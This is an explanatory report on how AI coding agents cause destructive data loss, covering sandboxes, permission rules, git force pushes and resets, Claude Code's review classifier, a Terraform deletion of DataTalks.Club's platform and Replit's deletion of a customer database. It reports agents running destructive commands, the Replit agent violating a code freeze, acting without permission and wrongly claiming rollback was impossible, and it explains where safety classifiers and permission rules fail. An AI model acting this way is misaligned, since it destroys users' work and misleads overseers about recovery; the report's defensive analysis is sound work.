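A sandbox limits what a deletion can reach. In Codex's default sandbox, the packaging script couldn't have emptied a notes folder outside the workspace without approval, even though the command string didn't contain `rm`.

The project itself remains exposed. If it is inside the home directory, as many projects are, `rm -rf ~` would fail on most of the user's files but would presumably still delete the project files. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files from inside a sandbox. *CC Safety Net*, the add-on's own description, points out that a sandbox doesn't recognize destructive operations within its boundary, including `git reset --hard`.

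The project's committed history would survive because the `.git` folder is read-only in Codex's sandbox. But git can't restore uncommitted edits, and it doesn't save files the developer has set to be ignored, which often include passwords, local settings and large datasets. Zhong and colleagues found that 17% of the incidents they could classify by recoverability involved a permanent partial loss, such as uncommitted work.

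Snapshots can fill much of this gap. AkitaOnRails treats them as the main safety net and recommends Btrfs, a Linux file system that writes changed data to a new place on disk instead of overwriting the old data. This lets a snapshot keep earlier versions of files, including uncommitted and ignored ones. But Zhong and colleagues note that rolling back a whole file system can also discard unrelated changes the user made since the snapshot.

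Other tools make deletion easier to undo. *omamori 0.4.1* documents a guard program that moves the targets of recursive `rm` commands to the trash. The program can also consider the target's path and git status to reduce false positives.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can restore the earlier state. In the 11 projects with hidden damage, Claude Code running on YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the user could still reject them. With this approach, nobody has to predict what a command will do. But YoloFS protects only the files on its own machine, so it could have helped GitLab only if it had been running on the database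 server.

Sandboxes have their own false positives. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites, project builds and access to GPUs. When a command fails, the harness may offer to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Protection also varies by operating system. According to the support reply in *Critical incident*, Cursor has a sandbox on macOS but no equivalent on Windows, where an allowed command can delete any file the user can.

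### How users respond to prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. It doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the difference may not be a real trend. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that many do read some dialogs. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single test command does.

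Many users see fewer prompts because they have written allow rules. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules such as `python:*` or `node:*`, which allow interpreters, the programs that run scripts. In practice, interpreter rules are almost as permissive as allowing every shell command. A rule for `node:*` in Claude Code would cover the command that deleted the Cursor user's notes.

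Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. The 62% figure combines very different choices, since a user may have turned off nearly every prompt or only stopped Claude Code from asking about `npm test`.

These are Anthropic's own figures, which it published while arguing that an automated reviewer should replace most prompts. They don't show that false positives caused the behavior. Some users may have tired of approving harmless cleanups, but others may have been working in disposable containers, where Anthropic considers bypass mode appropriate. A separate Anthropic experiment provides more direct evidence of inattention, because most of its 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

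Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and they conclude that users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. In one case, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection because it got in the way of cleaning up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

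## Git commands: force pushes, deleted remote branches and discarded work

Git keeps earlier versions of a project, so developers often count on it to undo an agent's mistakes. But some common git commands remove work from that history or overwrite edits that were never committed.

A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files that also records which commit came before it. A branch is a name that points to one commit, its tip, from which Git can follow those records back to all the earlier ones. A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub, and developers normally name the main one `origin`. `git push` sends new commits to a remote and moves the branch there to the new tip.

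### What a force push removes

By default, git updates a remote branch only if the new tip descends from the old one, so the push adds commits without removing any. The `--force` option turns this check off. According to Git's manual, it is meant only for cases where the user intends to lose history.

Such cases are common because of rebasing, which recreates a branch's commits on top of a newer starting point. Suppose an agent starts a branch called `payments` from commit M1 on `main`, adds commits A and B, and pushes them. `main` then gains a commit, M2. The agent rebases its branch onto M2, which produces two new commits, A' and B', with the same changes as A and B. It then runs this command:

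```
git push --force origin payments

Nobody else has pushed to the branch:
  remote branch before:   M1---A---B
  remote branch after:    M1---M2---A'---B'

A colleague has pushed C, D and E:
  remote branch before:   M1---A---B---C---D---E
  remote branch after:    M1---M2---A'---B'
```

In the first case, the branch loses A and B but gains copies of both, so no work is lost. In the second, it also loses three commits by a colleague, which nothing replaces. The agent may not know these commits exist if it last checked the remote before the colleague pushed. Anthropic counts it as an honest mistake when an agent wrongly thinks a branch is its own.

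Git would reject a plain push in both cases, because B' builds on neither B nor E. Rebasing normally leads to this rejection, so it doesn't tell the agent that a colleague's work is at risk.

An allow rule for `git *` lets the agent force-push both to its own branch and to the one it shares with a colleague, and the shared branch is a false negative. A deny rule for `git push *` blocks both pushes, which protects the colleague but is a false positive on the agent's own branch. A narrower deny rule, `git push --force *`, would let ordinary pushes through but still treat the two branches the same way. It also wouldn't match `git push origin payments --force`, an equally normal way to write the command. An ask rule helps only if the user knows what the colleague has pushed.

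The text of a force-push command may not show how many branches it affects. With git's usual settings, `git push --force` updates only the current branch. If `push.default` is set to `matching`, it updates every local branch that has a remote branch of the same name. Git's manual warns that this can overwrite remote branches whose local copies are out of date, so an agent repairing one branch could remove recent commits from several others.

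### When someone can recover the commits

A force push takes commits off a branch but doesn't immediately erase them. Git keeps a reflog, a local record of where each branch has pointed. *Some things are never truly lost* (Saidi, 2026) describes how the reflog saved more than two weeks of Saidi's work. He had meant to reset a branch to its copy on GitHub but reset it to `main` instead, then force pushed. The branch lost 46 commits both on his computer and on GitHub.

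Saidi had made the mistake himself and had started redoing the work when he asked Claude Code whether it had a copy. Claude Code found the branch's last commit in the reflog and restored everything with a single command, `git branch -f v11_0 1ebf4628`.

He was lucky that the commits were on his own computer and that he noticed at once. According to Git's documentation, reflog entries last 90 days by default, but only 30 days if their commits can't be reached from the branch's current tip. Once no reflog entry or branch refers to a commit, Git's cleanup can delete it after a two-week grace period.

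In the example, C, D and E should still be on the colleague's computer, but the agent's computer may never have had them. The user in *Recover commits deleted by force push*, a thread on GitHub's forum, had overwritten two commits without fetching them first. GitHub's support staff explained how to restore them, which is possible if the user knows the last commit before the push. A pull request (a proposal to merge a branch) and an issue still referred to the overwritten commits. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a page that lists force pushes with the user and commits involved, so a team can often find the commit it needs to restore.

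The push to the shared branch isn't exactly reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard, because the agent may need the colleague or GitHub to supply the commits. If other people have built on B', someone also has to combine the two histories.

### What `--force-with-lease` checks

Git records where each remote branch was when it last fetched from the remote. With `--force-with-lease`, a push overwrites the remote branch only if the branch is still at that point. In the example, the agent's local record would show B while the remote branch was at E, so the push would fail. It would succeed if nobody else had pushed.

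Background fetches can defeat this check, as Git's manual explains. Some editors and scheduled jobs run `git fetch` in the background, which updates the local record to E without adding C, D and E to the agent's branch. The push then goes through and removes them. A second option, `--force-if-includes`, also requires that the local branch has at some point incorporated the recorded tip. Alternatively, the user can name the exact commit that the remote branch should be at, which makes background fetches irrelevant to the check.

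| Command or rule | Nobody else has pushed | Colleague pushed, no fetch since | Colleague pushed, then a background fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--force`, with `git *` allowed | Pushes | Removes C, D and E | Removes C, D and E |
| Any push, with `git push *` denied | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `--force-with-lease`, with `git *` allowed | Pushes | Refuses | Removes C, D and E |
| The same with `--force-if-includes` | Pushes | Refuses | Refuses |

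In Claude Code, a user could deny `git push --force *` and allow `git push --force-with-lease *`, which the deny rule doesn't match. The rules still match only the command's text, but they steer the agent toward a command that makes git check the remote branch at the moment of the push. This is an improvement over allowing or denying every forced push.

Neither option checks whether the user wants to lose the old commits. Both would presumably have allowed Saidi's push, because nobody else had changed the branch and his local copy had contained all 46 commits.

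### "Clean up old branches"

Git protects remote branches less against deletion than against overwriting. According to the Git manual, a remote accepts a branch deletion unless its configuration or hooks forbid it, so an agent can delete the branch without `--force`.

Anthropic describes a case adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

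The agent knew it was deleting remote branches but didn't know whether the user wanted that, whereas the force push depended on a hidden fact about its target. "Old" was also ambiguous. Deleting a branch already merged into `main` would remove little more than a name, but another branch of the same age might hold a colleague's unfinished work.

"Irreversible" may be too strong, since anyone who still has a branch's last commit can recreate the branch. But recovery is less likely for old branches, because the people who worked on them may have deleted their copies, and months can pass before anyone looks for a missing branch.

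A deny rule for `git push *` would stop `git push origin --delete old-search` even if the user had named that branch and confirmed that its work was already in `main`. An allow rule for `git *` would permit both this command and the deletion in Anthropic's case.

Some commands delete branches without naming them. When a user pushes all branches with `--prune`, git removes every remote branch that has no local counterpart, which can include colleagues' branches that the user never downloaded. If a setting marks the remote as a mirror, even a plain `git push` overwrites and deletes remote branches to match the local ones. An approver that reads only `git push` can't tell whether this setting is on.

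### `git reset --hard` and uncommitted work

When `git reset --hard` moves a branch to an earlier commit, the later commits are usually easy to get back. According to Git's manual, Git saves the branch's previous tip under the name `ORIG_HEAD`, and the reflog records it too. Git's online book uses a hard reset as its example of how to recover lost commits.

The uncommitted edits that the command discards are much harder to recover, and it may also overwrite untracked files. Saidi concludes that almost every git operation that looks destructive affects only references and leaves the content intact. That is a useful correction for someone who has lost a branch, but it doesn't apply to uncommitted work.

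Git's manual gives routine uses for the command. One is to clear away a merge that has produced too many conflicts:

```
git reset --hard
```

This command discards only the failed merge if the working directory was clean beforehand, but it also erases any uncommitted edits to other files that were already there.

The manual also describes `git reset --keep`, which stops if a file it needs to change has uncommitted edits. Like `--force-with-lease`, it makes git check the current state before acting, so an allow rule for it is much safer than one for `git reset --hard *`. It can't always replace the hard reset because, for example, it doesn't run while a merge has unresolved conflicts, which is when many developers need a reset.

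### What Claude Code's reviewer now receives

In 2026 Anthropic changed how auto mode handles these commands, first by looking at what the user had asked for and then by adding information about the repository. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode blocks the following commands if the user didn't ask to discard local work:

- `git reset --hard`
- `git checkout -- .`, which discards edits to tracked files
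- `git clean -fd`, which deletes untracked files and folders
- `git stash drop`, which deletes edits that someone has set aside for later

It also blocks `git commit --amend`, which replaces the latest commit, unless the agent made that commit in the same session. Matins (2026), a digest of software updates, dates this version to June 19.

The June rule depends on authorization but not on the repository's state. An agent might reset a clean directory as a routine step that the user never mentioned, and blocking that reset would protect nothing. In August, Anthropic announced that the reviewing model, or classifier, now receives the output of `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work. The output lists the files that have changed since the last commit, so the classifier can distinguish a harmless reset from one that would erase work.

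`git status` doesn't show who made the edits or whether anyone wants them. Ten changed files might be the user's work from that morning, or they might be left over from an experiment that the agent is right to discard. The classifier also reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands, which may answer both questions if the agent made the edits itself.

The other August change makes Claude Code check whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted before it proceeds. `git push origin main` is routine if `origin` is the team's private repository, but it can expose confidential code if `origin` is public. The command contains only the remote's nickname, and the address is in git's settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says the classifier trusts only the remotes configured when the session started. If the agent later adds a remote or changes an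 address, the classifier treats the destination as external.

The current documentation describes a less thorough visibility check than the announcement did. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation shows that it is public. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the classifier doesn't receive command output, including the result of any visibility lookup. It could therefore misclassify a public repository with an unremarkable name as private.

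Anthropic has also relaxed its treatment of ordinary pushes. Willison, a software developer, quotes an early default rule that blocked pushes directly to `main` because they bypass review by colleagues. Later versions allowed routine pushes to the default branch, and Anthropic says the classifier has also allowed pushes to other existing branches since version 2.1.211. This removes a frequent false positive for people who work alone.

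Pushes to branches with names such as `production` or `release` still get separate scrutiny because they may deploy code. Pushes to the default branch don't, so a company that deploys from `main` may want an ask rule for `git push *`, which Claude Code applies before the classifier reviews anything.

Force pushes remain blocked unless the user specifically asks for one. According to the documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier sometimes misjudges whether the user has given consent. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient, such as a request to "Clean up the PR".

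Explicit consent doesn't make the force push in the earlier example safe, because a user who says "force-push this branch" may not know about C, D and E. Anthropic describes no check for new commits on the remote branch, so the classifier would probably allow the push whether or not there were any. `--force-with-lease` would remove much of this risk, because git would compare the remote branch with the local record after the user had given permission.

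### Branch protection on the server

The hosting service can also refuse a push. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can protect one branch, all branches, or those whose names match a pattern such as `*release*`. By default, a protection rule blocks force pushes to the matching branches and their deletion. An administrator can also require changes to go through a pull request approved by colleagues.

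These rules also use patterns, but GitHub compares them with the branch that the push would change. Protecting `main` therefore also covers a plain `git push` from that branch, and pushes from scripts, other agents and people. According to Git's manual, `--force` can't make a remote accept a push that its configuration denies.

GitHub's force-push restrictions also depend on who is pushing. An administrator can let particular people or teams force push to a branch while blocking everyone else. By default, the restrictions don't apply to repository administrators. A coding agent usually pushes with its user's credentials, so an administrator's agent is exempt as well. Teams can prevent this by applying the rules to administrators or by giving the agent an account with fewer rights.

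Branch protection suits branches such as `main`, where a force push is rarely right, but it fits the `payments` branch poorly. Protecting that branch blocks the agent's harmless push after a rebase, while leaving it unprotected lets through the push that removes the colleague's commits. GitHub can allow or block a force push by branch and identity, but neither shows whether the commits about to disappear have replacements. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan don't have branch protection.

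The server also can't stop `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` from running on a developer's computer, and it can't restore uncommitted edits because they never reached it.

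## Terraform at DataTalks.Club: the state file that decided what was destroyed

Unlike a forced push, which can include the name of the branch it will overwrite, `terraform destroy` can delete cloud infrastructure without naming it. What it deletes depends on a state file, usually in the directory where the command runs. In February 2026, Claude Code ran this command for Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. He expected it to remove some duplicate resources created earlier that evening. Instead, it deleted his DataTalks.Club community's live course platform, which held 2.5 years of students' work.

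### How Terraform works

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud infrastructure such as servers, networks and databases, which it manages as separate items called resources. Using it involves two kinds of file and three main commands:

- The configuration is a set of text files that describe the resources the developer wants. A database's entry might contain the line `allocated_storage = 5`, for 5 GB of disk space.
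- The state file records which real object each entry refers to. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the server called `foo` in the configuration is the machine `i-abcd1234` at the cloud provider. By default, Terraform keeps this file in the working directory.
- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and the existing infrastructure, then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.
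- `terraform apply` makes such a plan and carries it out, normally after the user types "yes".
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything that the state file lists, normally after the same confirmation.

If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if the real system is already running, because it doesn't search the cloud account for objects that resemble the configuration. HashiCorp tried something similar in early prototypes by recognizing objects by their tags, but some kinds of object can't carry tags.

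### The night of February 26

Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives a timeline of the incident. He added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

He was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, where the course platform already ran under Terraform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two projects separate. He added the new site to the existing Terraform setup anyway, so that the two projects could share a private network and a gateway server, saving perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

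He started at about 10 p.m. on a new laptop. He thought his state file was in Amazon's online storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had set Claude Code to skip permission prompts, so Claude Code began applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates of the production system.

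Grigorev told Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete them with the AWS command-line program. In the interview, he says he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he packed the Terraform folder on his old computer into an archive, copied it to the laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Claude Code unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice.

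Some of the duplicates wouldn't delete cleanly. Claude Code proposed `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more simply. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the command run. At about 11 p.m. he found the course platform offline. Its database, network, load balancers, container cluster and gateway server were gone.

```
State file made on the new laptop (lists the duplicates):
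    terraform destroy   ->  deletes the duplicates

State file from the old computer (lists production):
    terraform destroy   ->  deletes the course platform
```

The agent's argument was correct for the state file made on the laptop. But with the restored file in place, the command presumably didn't even remove the remaining duplicates, because they were created after that file.

The missing state file on the new laptop explains the duplicates, but running `terraform destroy` at that point would have removed only those. Production was at risk once the correct record of it was back in the folder. Fortune (2026) is therefore misleading when it traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the laptop that confused the automation about what was safe to delete. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* is also misleading when it calls the restored file outdated, because that file, though older,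 described the real system.

An approver that read the conversation as well as the command would have seen a request to delete duplicates, which the command seemed to fulfil. Its one clue would have been the earlier command that unpacked the archive, but it would also have needed to know that the archive contained a state file.

The slower method was easier to check because AWS's command for deleting a database includes the database's identifier, which an approver can compare with the name of the production database. When Claude Code switched to `terraform destroy`, the command no longer showed what would be deleted.

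### The missing backups

Grigorev stayed calm at first because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the backups were gone too. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, a deletion request specifies whether to keep the automated backups and whether to take a final snapshot. AWS doesn't delete manual snapshots. The request in this case was to delete everything.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied within 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows.

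Grigorev could not have counted on getting the data back. AWS says recovery might be possible for up to six days after a deletion, but it also says in *DeleteDBInstance* that automated backups can't be recovered. He had begun planning how to rebuild the records of the course in progress, but those of older courses would have been lost permanently. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, the deletion was not exactly reversible even though he got the data back, because he needed AWS to intervene.

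### How `terraform apply` deletes things

A deny rule for `terraform destroy *` would have stopped the command that night, but it would not stop every deletion, because `terraform apply` can delete resources too. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes `destroy` as an alias for one form of `apply`. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, an ordinary `apply` also deletes an object if its resource has been removed from the configuration but is still in the state file, and it deletes and recreates an object if someone changes a setting that the cloud provider can't alter in place.

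HashiCorp's *Upgrade RDS major version* works through an example with RDS, Amazon's managed database service. The user upgrades a PostgreSQL database from version 15 to 16 by editing two lines, one for the database and one for its parameter group, which is a separate resource that holds database settings. The plan, in shortened form, is:

```
aws_db_instance.education          update in place
    engine_version   "15" -> "16"

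aws_db_parameter_group.education   replace
    family           "postgres15" -> "postgres16"   (forces replacement)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The resource that Terraform destroys here is the parameter group, which contains no user data. The database keeps its contents.

An equally small edit can replace the database itself. In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user added `storage_encrypted = true` to encrypt an existing database. Terraform planned to delete the database and create another. A reply pointed to the code that makes Terraform replace a database whenever this setting changes. The user lost nothing because a safeguard in the configuration made the plan fail.

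The table compares these edits with a storage increase from HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*. The forum thread doesn't give its plan's counts, so the counts in the last row are what Terraform would report for replacing one resource and changing nothing else.

| Edit made before `terraform apply` | To add | To change | To destroy | Effect on the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase storage from 5 to 10 GB | 0 | 1 | 0 | Grows, keeps its data |
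| Upgrade PostgreSQL from 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Upgraded, keeps its data |
| Turn on storage encryption | 1 | 0 | 1 | Deleted and replaced with an empty one |

The command is `terraform apply` in all three rows. The counts help, but the upgrade and the encryption change each destroy one resource, so an approver also has to know which resource will be destroyed.

Some users do lose data this way. In *Terraform destroys everytime when I apply some changes to Aurora instance*, gajalakshmi2901 reports that small changes, such as a different machine type, made Terraform delete a whole database cluster and everything in it, then re-create the cluster. The first person to reply said there could be many causes and asked to see the plan, so the report is better evidence that this happens than of why it happens.

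### Four permission rules, tested on two systems

HashiCorp's storage tutorial also provides a good disposable test stack. The user creates 14 resources, including a database. They then enlarge the database, add a replica and delete all 15 resources to avoid further charges. This takes four `apply` commands and one `destroy`, and all five are harmless.

The table's production examples are the storage increase, the encryption change, and the `destroy` command from Grigorev's case. The table assumes that the agent skips Terraform's own confirmation prompt, as Grigorev's did, and that the database has no other protection.

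| Rule | Test stack: four applies, one destroy | Production: more storage | Production: encryption | Production: destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `terraform *` | All run | Runs | Data lost | Everything lost |
| Deny `terraform destroy *`, allow the rest | Applies run, cleanup blocked | Runs | Data lost | Blocked |
| Deny both `apply` and `destroy` | All blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
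| Ask about both | Five prompts | Prompt | Same prompt | Prompt |

Allowing every command is fine on the test stack but reckless on production. The rule against `destroy` wrongly blocks a cleanup that saves money and wrongly allows the edit that empties the database. Denying both commands prevents the losses, but then the agent can't build a test system or add disk space, and a person has to run every change.

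An approval prompt before the first `apply` would probably have helped Grigorev, since he was already puzzled by the hundred resources and needed time to stop the agent. A prompt before `terraform destroy` would probably not have helped, because he knew which command the agent was about to run and thought it made sense.

Terraform's confirmation prompt is more informative than a typical harness prompt. It lists and counts the resources and, before a `destroy`, warns that "There is no undo." For Grigorev, it would have listed the production database. But in the timeline, Grigorev attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which carries out the plan without waiting for a "yes". Agents often run Terraform this way because nobody is there to answer.

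### Checking the saved plan

A harness or deployment system can read the plan before it lets Terraform act. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` saves the plan to a file.
2. `terraform show -json tfplan` converts it to a structured list that gives each resource's type and the action Terraform will take.
3. A policy program reads the list and accepts or rejects the plan.
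4. If the program accepts it, `terraform apply tfplan` carries out that plan.

Without a saved plan, a later `terraform apply` would make a new one, which might differ from the plan the program checked. `terraform destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan, so to check deletions as well, a team has to block that command and have the agent save a deletion plan, then apply it.

A tutorial from Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy checker, gives each Terraform plan a score. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an auto-scaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 10, and deleting one adds 100. The policy accepts plans that score below 30, a limit named `blast_radius`, provided they don't change access permissions. A plan to create one group and one server scores 11 and passes. With three groups and one server, the score is 31 and the plan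 fails.

The sample policy assigns no points to databases, so a plan that only deleted the production database would score 0 and pass. The policy is a teaching example, but a real one could have the same gap if its author forgot a resource type. The plan gives the checker much better information than the command string does, but someone still has to write good rules for it.

A better rule for this case is to reject any plan that deletes an `aws_db_instance` resource, as a reply to the user ooh suggests in the HashiCorp forum thread *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?* This rule accepts the storage increase and the PostgreSQL upgrade but rejects the encryption change. No rule that matches only the text `terraform apply` can make that distinction. The plan-based rule would also have rejected the deletion of DataTalks.Club's database.

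However, the rule wrongly blocks the final cleanup of the test stack because the stack contains two databases. If Grigorev's interrupted `apply` had created a duplicate database, the rule would have blocked its removal too. The policy therefore needs data on which databases are in production. A team can supply this because Open Policy Agent accepts other data as input, including the user's identity, the state file and information from AWS.

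A policy that rejected plans to create more than, say, 20 resources would have stopped the first `apply` earlier in the evening, leaving no duplicates to clean up.

These checks protect production only if nobody can forget to run them, so the reply to ooh recommends running production changes through an automated system. The cost can be low, since the free edition of HashiCorp's hosted service includes up to five policies, according to its *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. Grigorev considered Atlantis, a tool that ties Terraform changes to code review, but decided that approving his own requests would be overkill for a one-person project.

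### Protecting the database itself

When deletion protection is on, AWS refuses to delete a database, whichever program sends the request and whatever the state file contains. The setting is on by default for databases that users create through AWS's web console. Grigorev had created his with Terraform, and he turned the setting on after the incident.

Because the setting belongs to the database, a team can turn it on for production and leave it off for tests. `terraform destroy` would then succeed on the test stack but fail to delete the production database, without any permission rule. The setting would have saved Grigorev's data, but the site would probably still have gone down because the setting doesn't cover the load balancers or the container cluster. Grigorev acknowledges that someone with sufficient access can turn it off, but he values it as a barrier against accidents.

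Terraform has its own safeguard, `prevent_destroy`, which stopped the encryption change in the forum thread. When a resource has this setting, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete it. HashiCorp recommends using it sparingly because it makes some changes impossible and blocks `terraform destroy`. The setting accepts only a fixed value, so a developer who builds the test and production systems from one configuration can't turn it on for production alone. The protection is also lost if someone removes the resource's entry from the configuration, because the setting is part of that entry.

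In the reply to ooh, `prevent_destroy` ranks below a plan check, and both rank below running Terraform with credentials that can't delete the database. AWS enforces that restriction, so it holds even if a setting is missing or a check is skipped. However, replacing the database for a legitimate reason then requires a person with greater access.

### What Grigorev changed

| Safeguard | Did he adopt it? | What it would have done on February 26 |
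|---|---|---|
| State file in Amazon's online storage | Yes | Prevented the duplicates |
| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Yes | Kept the new site's changes away from the course platform |
| `prevent_destroy` on the database | Yes | Made the `destroy` plan fail |
| AWS deletion protection | Yes | Saved the database, but probably not the rest of the site |
| Backups outside Terraform | Yes | Shortened the recovery |
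| Running Terraform commands himself | Yes | Given him a chance to read the plan |
| Automated check on the saved plan | Not among his listed changes | Stopped the first `apply` or the `destroy`, depending on the policy |
| Separate AWS accounts | No | Put production out of reach of credentials for the other account |

Moving the state file online fixed the original fault because every computer now uses the same record. HashiCorp recommends this for teams, along with locking, which keeps two people from running Terraform at the same time. But `terraform destroy` is no safer, because with the correct state always loaded, it will target production every time someone runs it in that folder.

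Claude Code had recommended a separate project at the start. A new project should start with an empty state, so a missing state file on the laptop would have been harmless, and Grigorev would have had no reason to bring the production archive into that folder.

His new backups are independent of both the database and Terraform's state. This matters because Terraform can delete backups that AWS would otherwise keep. In HashiCorp's upgrade tutorial, the user takes a manual snapshot before changing anything, but creates it as a Terraform resource. The final `terraform destroy` removes 20 resources, including the snapshot.

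Grigorev also automated a daily test of the backups. At about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from the night's backup, checks that it can read from it, and shuts it down to save money. It then deletes the test database from the day before. A rule that blocked all database deletions in his account would break this safeguard.

In his first account of the incident, Grigorev said that agents would no longer run Terraform for him. Claude Code could help produce a plan, but he would review it and run the commands himself. This has the same effect as denying both `apply` and `destroy`, so harmless changes also take extra work. It relies on his attention, but he would be looking at the plan, and he had noticed the first mistake because he saw a long list of unexpected resources.

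He decided against separate AWS accounts because of the extra administration, though he says he would use them if he had a team for each service. Separate accounts would give strong protection only if the agent had no production credentials. If one laptop held the logins for both accounts, a command could still run against the wrong account.

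## Two deleted databases: Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting apps by describing them, deleted live data belonging to one of its customers. In April 2026, a stored token with access to production let an agent delete the database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The outcome depended on a connection setting at Replit and on the token's permissions at PocketOS, not on a state file as in Grigorev's case.

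### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had asked for a front end to a database of business contacts. He had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production. The project's `replit.md` file contained an instruction for the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission.

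On July 18, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. His account on SaaStr says the deleted data included 1,206 executives' records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The data was real, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he described the project as a demo app.

In a statement quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which he wrote "should never be possible". He didn't name the command. That detail comes from the agent's own messages, which Lemkin published as screenshots. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest version. The agent wrote that it saw the database appeared empty, panicked, and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. It said it had thought this was safe because Drizzle, the project's database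 tool, reported "No changes detected."

The explanation is not fully consistent. If the database already appeared empty, something else may have removed the data first. If Drizzle found nothing to change, the push should have done nothing. A later message includes the plural "database commands", so the agent may have run others. Masad promised a postmortem to determine what happened, but the reports that name `npm run db:push` rely on the agent's own account.

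The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every database version. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverts database changes. Lemkin tried it and posted on July 19 that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

### How `db:push` finds its database

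Like the `db:reset` script in the earlier example, a `db:push` script typically acts on whichever database `DATABASE_URL` names. In a project that uses Drizzle, it usually runs `drizzle-kit push`, which compares the tables described in the project's code with the tables in the database, then alters the database to match. A typical project stores the details in three places:

```
package.json        "db:push": "drizzle-kit push"
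drizzle.config.ts   take the database's address from DATABASE_URL
environment         DATABASE_URL = the address of a test or live database
```

The effect also depends on how the code and the database differ. If the code describes a new column, the push adds it and keeps the existing rows, but if a developer has removed a table from the code, the push can delete that table and its data. Drizzle's `--force` option approves such losses automatically, and a project can include it in the script, so that it doesn't appear in the command `npm run db:push`.

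Prisma, which makes a similar tool, says that push commands are meant for development but look attractive to an agent trying to fix something. It admits that older versions of its tool suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, whenever they encountered a database state they couldn't handle. An agent that follows a tool's advice after an error behaves much as a developer would.

Looking up `DATABASE_URL` might not have helped in Lemkin's case. According to heise online, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. An approver would presumably have found the same address that the agent had been using all week. The approver also needed to know that this database held the live records, which Lemkin himself hadn't realized.

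The freeze made the push unauthorized regardless of what it did to the data, so an approver that read the conversation or `replit.md` could have blocked the command without knowing anything about the database. An allow rule for `npm run *` allows the command both before and during a freeze. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so this one was only an instruction to the model. On July 20, Lemkin complained that the agent had violated the freeze again within seconds of his posting about the problem.

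### PocketOS: one web request

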